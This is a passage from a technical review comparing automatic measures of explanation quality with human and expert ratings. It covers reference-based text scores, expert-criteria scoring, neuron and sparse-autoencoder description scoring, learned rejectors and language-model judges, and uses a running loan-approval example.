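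The reference explanations had received top marks for both informativeness and clarity. BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared word sequences, did poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.13 with informativeness when it counted sequences of up to four words. BLEURT, which uses a language model and can recognise some paraphrases, did best, with correlations of 0.39 for informativeness and 0.34 for clarity.

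The raters were not very consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.377 for informativeness. If three people rated each explanation, their combined rating would have a reliability of about 0.65, and correcting for this would raise BLEURT's correlation with the ratings from 0.39 to about 0.49. These figures may be too high because Clinciu and colleagues had already removed the explanations on which raters disagreed most. People wrote all the explanations, so the study did not test faithfulness to a model.

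*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select the sentences that support each answer. The explanations are extracts, and the reference explanations are sentences chosen by people. The study covered ten real systems from a public leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each of the 75 crowd workers rated 25 answers from one system.

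The leaderboard's main score correlated moderately with people's ratings of how well the explanations helped them understand the answer. Most of the other correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5 (Kendall's tau). Scores for the answers tracked people's judgements of whether the answers were correct, but no score for the explanations matched any rating nearly as well. These results compare 15 whole systems, so they don't show whether scores and ratings agree on individual cases.

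Schuff and colleagues also calculated the correlations for systems submitted within the same 12 months. As that window moved forward, the correlations between the leaderboard score and the ratings fell, and some became negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. That is plausible, since developers were competing on this score. But there were only ten real systems to divide among the windows, so the decline could also be due to chance.

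Other research from that period found similarly weak relationships. Schuff and colleagues cite a large study by Kayser and colleagues, which compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of explanations for answers about images. The best score had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings.

### Recent human ratings

Reference-based scores are still in use. Wang and colleagues included one in their study of quantization and also collected human ratings. Their 48 participants were all native English speakers and did not need expertise in explainability. They rated explanations from three sizes of Qwen2.5 model, with and without compression, for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale.

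The raters agreed unusually well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for written explanations, compared with 0.16 for the neurosurgeons who rated heatmaps. The task, deciding whether one short sentence follows from another, may have helped, because any reader can do it and an explanation that makes no sense is easy to spot.

Compression lowered human ratings of the explanations by up to 8.5% and their faithfulness scores by up to 3.9%. That both fell is mildly encouraging for using faithfulness as a proxy for human ratings. But these are averages for whole models, and they would look the same if compression had made some explanations unfaithful and different ones incoherent. Language models that graded the same explanations agreed with one another far more than with the human raters.

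### Reasoning as an expert would

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) argue in *T-FIX* that faithfulness and plausibility do not capture *expert alignment*, which is whether an explanation uses the criteria an expert in the field would use. For example, a model might correctly predict from a patient's demeanour that they will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and accurately give demeanour as its reason. An average reader might accept this explanation, but a doctor would want to see age and temperature.

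T-FIX covers seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. For each task, a language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, and specialists then removed, added and refined entries. Ten specialists took part in all. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes the condition more likely to progress quickly.

Another language model then scores each explanation in three stages:

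1. It splits the explanation into single claims.
2. It discards claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction, and groups the rest by the criterion they relate to.
3. It judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0).

Each claim receives the highest score of any group it belongs to. Discarded claims and claims that fit no criterion get 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

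Suppose the lender's officers agree on three criteria: high income compared with debt, at least two years in the same job, and no recent missed payments. An explanation of the approval contains five claims.

| Claim | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She earns £48,000 | Income compared with debt | 1 |
| She owes £9,000 | Income compared with debt | 1 |
| Her job seems fairly settled | Time in job | 0.5 |
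| She lives in the north | None | 0 |
| She will probably repay | Discarded, since it repeats the prediction | 0 |

The score is 2.5/5, or 0.5. The explanation loses nothing for omitting missed payments, because the average includes only the claims it makes. An explanation with only the first two claims would get a perfect 1. Havaldar and colleagues did not intend every explanation to cover every criterion, and say that most good ones use three to five.

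With T-FIX, the officers would write their criteria once, and the software could then score all thousand applications. The overlap measures used for X-rays, by contrast, need an expert's help with every new case.

The evidence that the scores match expert opinion is still thin. Six doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the specialists, checked the program's work on 35 explanations, five for each task, and Havaldar and colleagues report substantial agreement. The specialists themselves each examined 10 to 20 claims during interviews and mostly agreed with the program's labels. Agreement was best in physics and psychology. In medicine, where a criterion may require several symptoms at once, reaching that level of agreement took further changes to the program's instructions. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that the check should have been larger and involved more experts. It also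 covered only the labels for individual claims, so it does not show whether a doctor would consider an explanation that scores 0.4 worse than one that scores 0.8.

The researchers used T-FIX to score six language models available in January 2026. Scores varied more between tasks than between models. GPT-5.2-Pro, for example, averaged 0.901 on maps of matter in the universe and 0.425 on sepsis. Asking the models to question their own reasoning or to break the problem into smaller questions generally did not help.

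Across the tasks, expert alignment had little or no correlation with the accuracy of the models' predictions. Havaldar and colleagues take this as a sign that today's models do not rely on expert reasoning. It could also mean that the explanations did not describe how the models reached their answers.

T-FIX can't distinguish between these possibilities because it examines the text and the input but never tests the model. It would give the highest score to software that named income and debts as the reasons for a decision it had based on region.

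## Descriptions of neurons and internal features

A language model can also write a short description of one part of a network, such as a neuron. Each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, for every token (a word or part of a word) that the network reads. The description "names of months", for example, is a claim that the neuron's activation is high for those tokens. Anyone with access to the network can check the claim by running the network on a lot of text and looking at which tokens activated the neuron.

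There are far too many descriptions to check this way. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, researchers also began to describe the features of *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity using a long list of features, which can number in the millions, with only a few active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) put the cost of describing a million features at $200.

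### Simulation and detection

Bills and colleagues introduced *simulation scoring*. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of the neuron. GPT-4 then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

In *detection scoring*, from Paulo and colleagues, a language model reads the description of a feature and answers only yes or no to whether each text activates it. One way to score the answers is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of activating texts the model accepts and the share of other texts it rejects. *Fuzzing* is similar, but some tokens in each text are marked and the model decides whether those tokens fit the description.

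EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Here are invented activations for six texts, with one number per text instead of one per token, and the predictions that follow from three descriptions.

| Text | Real activation | "The word *stop*" | "*Stop* after *don't*" | "*Stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
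| Don't stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| They won't stop talking | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait at the bus stop | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| He ran a stop sign | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The car is red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She went home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Simulation score** | | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| **Detection score** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Both scores rank the correct description first. Detection can't distinguish between the other two, because one wrongly matches half of the inactive texts and the other fails to match half of the active ones.

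### Agreement with people

Bills and colleagues checked that people also preferred the descriptions with higher simulation scores, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*. The check was meant to rule out the possibility that a description could help GPT-4 predict activations without making sense to a person. But most of the scores were low. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. A reviewer looking for every poor description would have had to read nearly all of them.

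Paulo and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of individual descriptions. People rated how well a description fitted a text, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The ratings covered 81 descriptions and 700 texts, and each description's rating was averaged over at least five texts.

| Score | Rank correlation with people's ratings | Cost of scoring 100,000 features |
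|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.32 | $50 |

With 81 descriptions, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing may not be better than the other two. The rating question also didn't account for descriptions that are too broad. "The word *stop*" fits "Don't stop now" quite well, and a rater who judges one text at a time has no reason to mark it down for also fitting "Wait at the bus stop".

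*C²R* (2026) proposes a way to train sparse autoencoders and includes a check in which three people repeated GPT-5-mini's task of predicting which texts would activate a feature, for 30 features. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, and the scores calculated from the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.74. The correlation is more informative, because if most texts left the feature inactive, two judges could agree on nearly all of them by answering no.

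In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated descriptions of 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.865, which is unusually high for experts rating explanations. The paper concludes that its automatic score agrees with human judgement. However, the sample deliberately included features with low, middling and high scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than an ordinary sample would.

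### The Machine Interpretability Score

The best agreement comes from image models. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) explain a *unit* (a neuron or a group of neurons) with example images instead of words. They wanted to predict how well people do on an existing test. In the test, a participant sees a set of images that strongly activate the unit and a set that activate it least. The participant then sees two new images, one from each extreme, and picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating set, so guessing is right half the time.

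The *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS) comes from a program that takes the same test. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that other researchers had tuned to match human judgements. For each new image, the program calculates

Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating set − average similarity to the weakly activating set

and the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α × (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

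Δ₊ belongs to the new image that activates the unit, and Δ₋ to the other. σ is the function that turned the loan applicant's log-odds into a probability, and α sets the program's confidence. If Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.1 and α is 5, then p is σ(2), or 0.88. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such tests.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) with existing human results for 767 units from nine models, each tested with about 30 people. For individual units, the MIS correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. They estimate that noise in the human results would have limited a perfect predictor to 0.82. When scores were averaged for each model, the correlation was 0.98.

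They then used MIS to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in each of two models and gave the test to 236 new participants. Compared with randomly chosen units, people did better on the high-scoring units and worse on the low-scoring ones. The correlation was 0.85, though testing only extreme units inflates that figure. This is very close to what triage requires, because low scores identified the units that people would fail to understand before anyone had looked at them.

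Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tried to predict how well people understood a unit from its pattern of activations. They expected units to be easier to understand if they were active on few images or in one clear spot of an image, but found no meaningful relationship with either.

### Descriptions that are too broad

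A description that is too broad can score as well as the correct one if the sample contains no near misses, which are texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. The six texts above include two near misses for "the word *stop*", the bus stop and the stop sign, but near misses are rare in ordinary text. Bills and colleagues often scored descriptions on *top-and-random* samples, which mix the most strongly activating texts with random ones. If two random texts without "stop" replaced the two near misses, "the word *stop*" would get 0.99 for simulation and 1.00 for detection, the same as the correct description.

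*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this problem into two tests. Both start from labels that record which inputs contain the concept that best fits a neuron. The *missing labels* test deletes half of the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The *extra labels* test adds random labels until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. Either change should lower the score, and a measure passes if this happens for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. Here are the results on real neurons for seven of the 18 measures.

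| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Recall (share of activating inputs the description fits) | 99% | 0% |
| Precision (share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron) | 46% | 100% |

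Only five measures passed: correlation, intersection over union, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall matters because many human studies have measured it, by showing people only the most strongly activating images and asking whether the description fits. Those studies miss the same errors as the automatic scores, so the two could agree and both be wrong.

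Most failures happen because neurons and features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 texts out of 10,000, and a description fits those 10 and another 10. Half of the texts it fits are inactive, so its intersection over union is 0.5. But its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive texts. A detection test with 100 random inactive texts would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten mistakes. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive texts needs more work.

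### Strong activations and effects on the output

Descriptions can also be too narrow, usually because the language model that wrote them was given only the strongest activations. If every example contained "don't stop", the model would have no evidence that the feature also activates on "won't". Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top examples were concise and specific but less accurate on texts that activated the feature weakly. Testing on the top examples alone would have missed this loss of accuracy. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations improved the average scores but sometimes made the descriptions too broad.

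*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions with the most confident scores had high error rates. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this contrast between scores and error rates to top-and-random sampling. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that they affected the model's behaviour as their descriptions implied.

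A description of what activates a feature may not explain what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. The feature's detection score was 0.6, close to guessing. A low score can therefore mean that a reviewer should describe the feature's effect on the output instead of rewriting the description of what activates it.

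### Scoring without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a program could score if it ignored the description. On Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, the software that prepares fuzzing tests marks an average of 1.9 tokens in activating texts and 3.6 in inactive texts. For 500 features of a small GPT-2 model, a rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. This rule required the number of marks the software puts on inactive texts, but a version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

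Simulation scores on the site's stored texts have a similar flaw. The software usually cuts each activating text so that the strongest activation is on the middle token, and always predicting that the activation is there gives an average correlation of 0.73.

According to Chen, a score of 0.84 is no evidence about a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Chen did not find that the language models exploit the number of marks, and does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong. A fairer test cuts texts at random places and compares each description with a shuffled one, taken from another feature. On such texts, one scoring model averaged a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. The score therefore does carry information, but it is much lower in this test.

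Other choices in preparing the test also affect scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben et al., 2026) found that these settings change scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder does. Chen also cites two 2026 studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, or given random features, scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. As with the saliency maps that survived randomisation, a good score does not show that the network has learned anything. A feature of a random network might well respond to the word "stop", and a description saying so would be correct.

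### Why people and scores agree more here

Correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for individual cases are higher than most of those for attributions. The most likely reason is that the human task has a right answer. The person and the program both predict whether a text activates a feature, and running the network shows whether they are right. In contrast, a loan officer who rates "debt" as a reason for refusal is giving an opinion that no existing record could prove wrong.

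When the right answer is known, researchers can test whether people or programs come closer to it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to mark which images contained a described concept, and about 13% of their answers were wrong. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the study, an automatic evaluation was about as accurate as 800 human answers per neuron. The researchers recommend relying on people alone only with a budget of more than 1,000 answers. However, they used everyday concepts, and they warn that crowd workers may undervalue descriptions that require specialist knowledge.

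The MIS is also the best indicator partly because it uses the same test the participants took, with a similarity measure tuned to human vision. The indicators based only on activation patterns failed. Nothing comparable to the MIS exists for the officer's judgement of a reason, unless it is built from her earlier judgements.

An accurate description of a feature addresses only some of the objections an expert might have. If a lender's language model has a feature that is active on the names of northern towns, the description "towns in the north" would score well, but a loan officer would still object to the model using that feature to decide loans.

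## Scorers trained on human ratings and language models as judges

The loan officer can supply what the fixed formulas lack by rating some explanations herself. A program can then learn to predict her ratings of new ones. A very simple version finds the most similar explanation she has already rated and copies its rating. Suppose she has rated three:

| Attributions (income, debt, tenure, region) | Officer's rating |
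|---|---|
| (2.0, −1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | 5 |
| (1.0, −2.0, 0.4, 0.1) | 4 |
| (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 1.8) | 1 |

A new explanation with scores (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 1.5) is closest to the one dominated by region, so the program predicts a rating of 1. Stability and faithfulness formulas could not make this prediction, because they give the same values whether the large score belongs to income or region.

The program would be no use to a lender whose data columns mean something else. It would also repeat the officer's mistakes, such as approving an explanation that falsely names income as the reason.

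### PASTA, a scorer for image explanations

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, trained a scorer called PASTA on 633,000 human ratings. They used 20 methods to explain classifiers' predictions on 1,000 photographs from four datasets. Fourteen of the methods produce heatmaps. The other six are concept-based methods, which list recognisable things, such as "wheel" or "beak", that counted towards the prediction.

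This gave about 21,100 explanations. Five of the 24 annotators answered six questions about each one on a five-point scale. The annotators all lived in India, and the researchers trained them for the task. These totals work out to about 4,400 explanations per annotator, but the paper reports 147.

PASTA first turns each explanation into an embedding, using an existing vision-language model. For a heatmap, the input is the photograph with the heatmap laid over it. For a concept-based explanation, it is a text listing the 15 most important concepts. Images and texts with related meanings get similar embeddings, so one scorer can handle both kinds of explanation.

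A small neural network then receives the embedding and the predicted label and outputs a rating. Its training target is the most common of the five human ratings. Besides penalising wrong ratings, the training penalises pairs in the wrong order:

penalty = max(0, −(difference in predicted ratings) × (difference in human ratings))

If people rated two explanations 4 and 2 but the network predicts 2.5 and 3, the penalty is −(−0.5 × 2) = 1. If it predicts 3 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.

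Kazmierczak and colleagues tested PASTA on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. The table gives the rank correlations of one version of PASTA and of a randomly chosen annotator with the most common human rating.

| Question | PASTA | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
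| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Would people of all backgrounds understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a light alteration of the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong alteration? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The annotator's figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own rating counts towards the most common rating. Even so, PASTA clearly predicts the group's opinion less well than a single annotator does. A more elaborate scoring step would probably not fix this, since a standard support vector machine, a much simpler model, also reached 0.50 on the matching question.

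The correlation of 0.50 also pools many methods and classifiers. Average ratings on the matching question ranged from 2.00 for one combination of method and classifier to 3.50 for another, so part of PASTA's correlation could come just from detecting the type of heatmap. That would help a developer choose a method, but it would not help an officer whose explanations all come from the same method.

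As an outside check, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared PASTA with an existing benchmark of three methods and reported that the rankings were consistent. Guided Backpropagation came last in both. But RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, was well ahead of GradCAM in the benchmark and very slightly behind it in PASTA.

### Standard measures against the same ratings

An appendix to the PASTA paper has the most direct evidence so far on whether stability and faithfulness track human ratings of individual explanations. It correlates standard measures of the heatmaps with annotators' answers to each question. The rank correlations below are for the question of whether the explanation matched the annotator's own.

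| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, with four ways of replacing pixels | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Maximum sensitivity (low means stable), with two kinds of noise | −0.33 and −0.30 |
| Sparseness (high means that few pixels hold most of the score) | −0.13 |

Faithfulness scores gave the researchers almost no information about the ratings. The formula, which was very similar to the one Stradiotti and colleagues use, seems to have measured the classifier more than the explanation. Average faithfulness was between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method on the ResNet50 classifiers, and 0.02 for every method on the other two types. The score may vary too little between methods on the same classifier to track anyone's opinion, so the result is stronger evidence against this formula than against faithfulness in general.

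Stability did better, as more stable heatmaps tended to get higher ratings. The correlation of 0.3 is about the level at which an indicator might start to help with triage, though Kazmierczak and colleagues call it very weak. It is also more than half of what PASTA achieved after training on the ratings, although PASTA was tested on unseen methods, which is harder.

However, some of the correlation comes from differences between methods. Across the published averages for the 38 combinations of heatmap method and classifier, maximum sensitivity and the ratings correlate at about −0.66. The appendix gives no correlations within a single method, which the loan officer would need.

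The annotators were probably not reacting to instability itself, because they saw only the original explanation when they answered the question about matching. Even when they saw an explanation before and after a light alteration, their ratings of how much it had changed correlated with maximum sensitivity at only 0.10 to 0.17. Perhaps unstable methods also tend to produce messy heatmaps, which people dislike.

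The negative correlation for sparseness means that people slightly preferred heatmaps that covered more of the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that PASTA also tends to score large heatmaps higher.

### Optimising for the scorer

PASTA sees the heatmap and the predicted label but never runs the classifier, so it cannot tell whether the heatmap is true. Kazmierczak and colleagues show what can happen if a method aims for a high PASTA score. RISE normally gives each random mask a weight according to how probable the class remains when only part of the image is visible. They changed the weight to

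weight = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × class probability

With some weight on both terms, the heatmap in one example became a little more precise. With λ = 1, heatmaps highlighted areas that RISE had not found important and left out others. The class probability is the only term that requires running the classifier, and it has no weight at λ = 1, so the heatmap no longer describes how the classifier behaves.

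Using PASTA only to choose among finished explanations is safer. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring explanation for each image, the average faithfulness correlation was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the explanations. Selecting this way did not measurably reduce faithfulness, which was close to zero in both cases.

### A rejector for tables of data

Loan applications are tables of numbers, so a scorer for them can take the attributions directly as input. In *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a rejector of this kind, called ULER. A later version of the paper, *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, renames the method REX and changes its inputs and tests.

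| | ULER (July 2025) | REX (later version) |
|---|---|---|
| What the rejector sees | Attributions | Attributions, stability and faithfulness |
| Source of simulated labels | Agreement with another model's explanation | Stability, faithfulness and plausibility combined |
| AUROC on simulated labels | 0.75 to 0.93 on eight datasets | 0.67 to 0.99 on five datasets |
| AUROC on football ratings | 0.63 | 0.64 |

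Training starts with explanations that people have labelled good or bad. The raters also flag any feature whose score looks wrong to them, and the software uses the flags to create extra training examples:

new score = old score + s × random noise

s is 1 for features that may change and 0 for the rest, and the noise is larger for features whose scores usually vary more. If the officer calls (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 1.5) bad and flags region, the software keeps region's score of 1.5 and changes the others. One copy might be (0.5, −0.4, 0.1, 1.5). The software labels this copy bad too, because it still has the score she flagged. If she calls (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0.1) good but flags region, the software changes only region's score and labels the copy good.

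The flags improved AUROC by only about 2% on average in both versions, and even without the flags, both rejectors beat the alternatives.

A support vector machine then learns a boundary between good and bad explanations and gives each new explanation a score. The system rejects every case whose score falls below a threshold. This threshold can be based on how many cases people have time for or on the share of bad explanations in the training data.

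Surprisingly, giving ULER the input data as well as the explanation cut its AUROC by about 16%, and adding the prediction cut it by about 3%. Stradiotti and colleagues think there were too few labels to learn how explanations relate to cases. Without the input data, though, a rejector can't check whether an attribution fits the applicant. A score of −1.5 for debt makes sense for someone with large debts but looks wrong for someone with none.

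### Simulated experts

Most of the published tests use simulated experts. For ULER, the researchers trained a random forest to stand in for the expert and a simpler linear model to make the predictions. They explained both models with Kernel SHAP. They counted an explanation of the linear model as bad if its correlation with the random forest's explanation of the same case was below 0.25. Depending on the dataset, 1% to 48% of explanations were bad.

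Here are the AUROCs for seven of the datasets. "Adapted PASTA" is PASTA's scoring network without the image embedding, retrained on the same labels as ULER.

| Dataset | Faithfulness alone | Adapted PASTA | ULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| creditcard | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| adult | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| churn | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| news | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| wine | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| parkinson | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
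| appliances | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Faithfulness alone did nearly as well as the trained rejectors on the churn data but no better than guessing on three other datasets. We would expect roughly this pattern if faithfulness tracks plausibility only when the model's reasons resemble the expert's. A lender would need to collect some ratings to find out which kind of dataset it had.

The averages are a little more encouraging for triage. When each method rejected between 1% and 25% of cases, ULER left about 31% fewer bad explanations among the accepted ones than random rejection did, 21% fewer than faithfulness did, and 24% fewer than stability did. Together, these figures suggest that faithfulness left roughly 13% fewer than random rejection, and stability roughly 9% fewer.

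The labels for REX cannot be used to answer the same question. An explanation's label depended partly on whether its stability and faithfulness scores passed a cut-off. The rejector received those same two scores as inputs, so it had some of the information used to set the labels. In one test on a dataset called iknl, a variant of REX that considered only faithfulness reached an AUROC of 0.71, almost the same as the full version's 0.72. Because faithfulness helped determine the labels, this result does not show that faithfulness tracks what people think.

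ULER's labels avoid this circularity, but a random forest is still a poor substitute for an expert. Its labels are easier to learn than a person's because they don't vary with fatigue or changes of mind.

### The football study

Both versions of the paper also report a test with real ratings. A model trained on 21,337 football shots from the top divisions of England, Spain, Germany and France estimated the chance that a shot would become a goal. The researchers explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from Italy's top division.

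They recruited 175 people who knew the sport. Each person saw 30 shots, with a diagram of the players' positions, the predicted chance of a goal, and arrows showing how much each feature, such as the distance to the goal, had raised or lowered that chance. Participants rated their agreement with the prediction and the explanation separately, and could flag features that the model seemed to have misused. Separate ratings may have helped keep participants' opinions of the prediction from influencing their ratings of the explanation.

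Five people rated each explanation, and explanations with an average below 3 out of 5 counted as bad. The researchers then removed participants who failed an attention check, gave every explanation the same score, or never flagged a feature. They also removed explanations on which the raters disagreed too much, which left 718 of the 1,050.

REX reached an AUROC of 0.64 on these ratings, compared with 0.53 for the adapted PASTA and 0.46 for the model's confidence. If a fifth of a thousand explanations were bad and the scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.64 would put about 37 bad ones among the lowest-scoring hundred, compared with 20 in a random hundred. This AUROC is useful but far below REX's on most of the simulated datasets. A real review queue would also include explanations that people disagree about, which the study left out.

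Stradiotti and colleagues attribute the low figure to disagreement among raters, and expect a rejector to do better when one expert supplies all the labels. The lender could test this by having one officer do all the rating, but the rejector would then also learn that officer's quirks.

Neither version reports how well stability or faithfulness alone separates the good football explanations from the bad ones, even though the researchers had the formulas and the ratings. The first version concludes that such measures cannot predict whether users will agree with an explanation, but its evidence for this comes from the simulated experts.

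Comparing ULER with REX gives one piece of indirect evidence about the value of stability and faithfulness scores. ULER took only the attributions as input and scored 0.63, while REX also took stability and faithfulness scores and reached 0.64. If the two versions are otherwise comparable, the extra scores added almost nothing. They could still have some value when used alone, because the attributions may already contain the same information.

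### Asking a language model for the rating

A lender with no ratings to learn from could ask a general-purpose language model to judge explanations. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *XAI-ARENA* with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They trained four types of model on artificial and real tables of data and explained the models with five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. GPT-5.4 then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, usefulness for deciding what to do next, and faithfulness. It did so in four roles: machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user.

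The prompt included the explanation, the explanation method and the type of model. If the explanation was for a single prediction, the prompt also included that prediction and some of the input data. GPT-5.4 could not run the model being explained, so it had no direct way to answer the question about faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning.

For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared its faithfulness ratings with computed measures:

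| Computed measure | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4's faithfulness rating |
|---|---|
| Stability of the feature ranking | 0.749 |
| Stability of the scores (cosine similarity) | 0.738 |
| Overlap of the top features | 0.664 |
| Change in output as top features are removed | −0.127 |

The correlation between explanations' stability and their faithfulness ratings may overstate how well GPT-5.4 recognises stable explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues warn that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher faithfulness ratings, which could account for part of the correlation.

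The difference between explanation methods could account for all of the correlation between stability and rating. Suppose half the explanations come from SHAP and half from LIME, and every SHAP explanation beats every LIME explanation on both stability and rating. If stability and rating are unrelated within each method, and there are no ties, the rank correlation is still 0.75.

GPT-5.4's ratings depended heavily on the method. SHAP's average faithfulness rating was 2.23 points higher than LIME's, and the choice of method explained about 87% of the variation across all five methods. Since the prompt named the method, the ratings may reflect SHAP's better reputation. Removing the names and calculating the correlation separately for each method would help test this.

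Presentation affected the ratings too. Adding a chart to the text raised the average rating on all eight qualities, including faithfulness, even though the chart showed the same scores as the text and so did not describe the model any more accurately.

### Checking the judge against people

In the human check, 48 people recruited online rated explanations of two models' predictions about whether the same telephone customer would leave. The comparison with GPT-5.4 used four text explanations, two from SHAP and two counterfactual. Each was rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings with a rank correlation of 0.693.

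Most of those 32 points differ in the question asked rather than the explanation rated. If people and GPT-5.4 both tend to rate explanations high on clarity and low on revealing a model's inner workings, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest.

The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem, but each is based on only four explanations. They ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness in deciding what to do next, where people and GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders. Two random rankings of four items match perfectly once in 24 times, so even a correlation of 1.00 is weak evidence. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and do not propose that language models replace human raters.

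The check also provides little evidence about how well GPT-5.4 plays each role. Its ratings for simplicity were 1.84 points higher when it played a developer than when it played an end user, but the researchers averaged the roles before comparing them with people. It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 would rate like a loan officer when playing one.

Another language model might also give different ratings. The researchers repeated 9,988 of the evaluations with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 for faithfulness and 0.67 for how understandable the explanation was overall. Mistral's ratings of overall understandability correlated at only 0.18 with GPT-5.4's and −0.02 with Claude's.

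Agreement between language models does not show that they agree with people, as the ratings collected by Wang and colleagues illustrated. Judges with similar training may make the same mistakes, so averaging their ratings could make the result more consistent without making it more accurate.

Stradiotti and colleagues used a language model differently, to replace the human raters who train the rejector. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a description of the task and some SHAP scores, and asked it for a rating from 1 to 5 and a list of suspicious features. With those ratings as the plausibility part of the labels, REX reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87. A rejector can therefore learn labels based partly on Llama's ratings, but the researchers did not test whether those ratings match people's.

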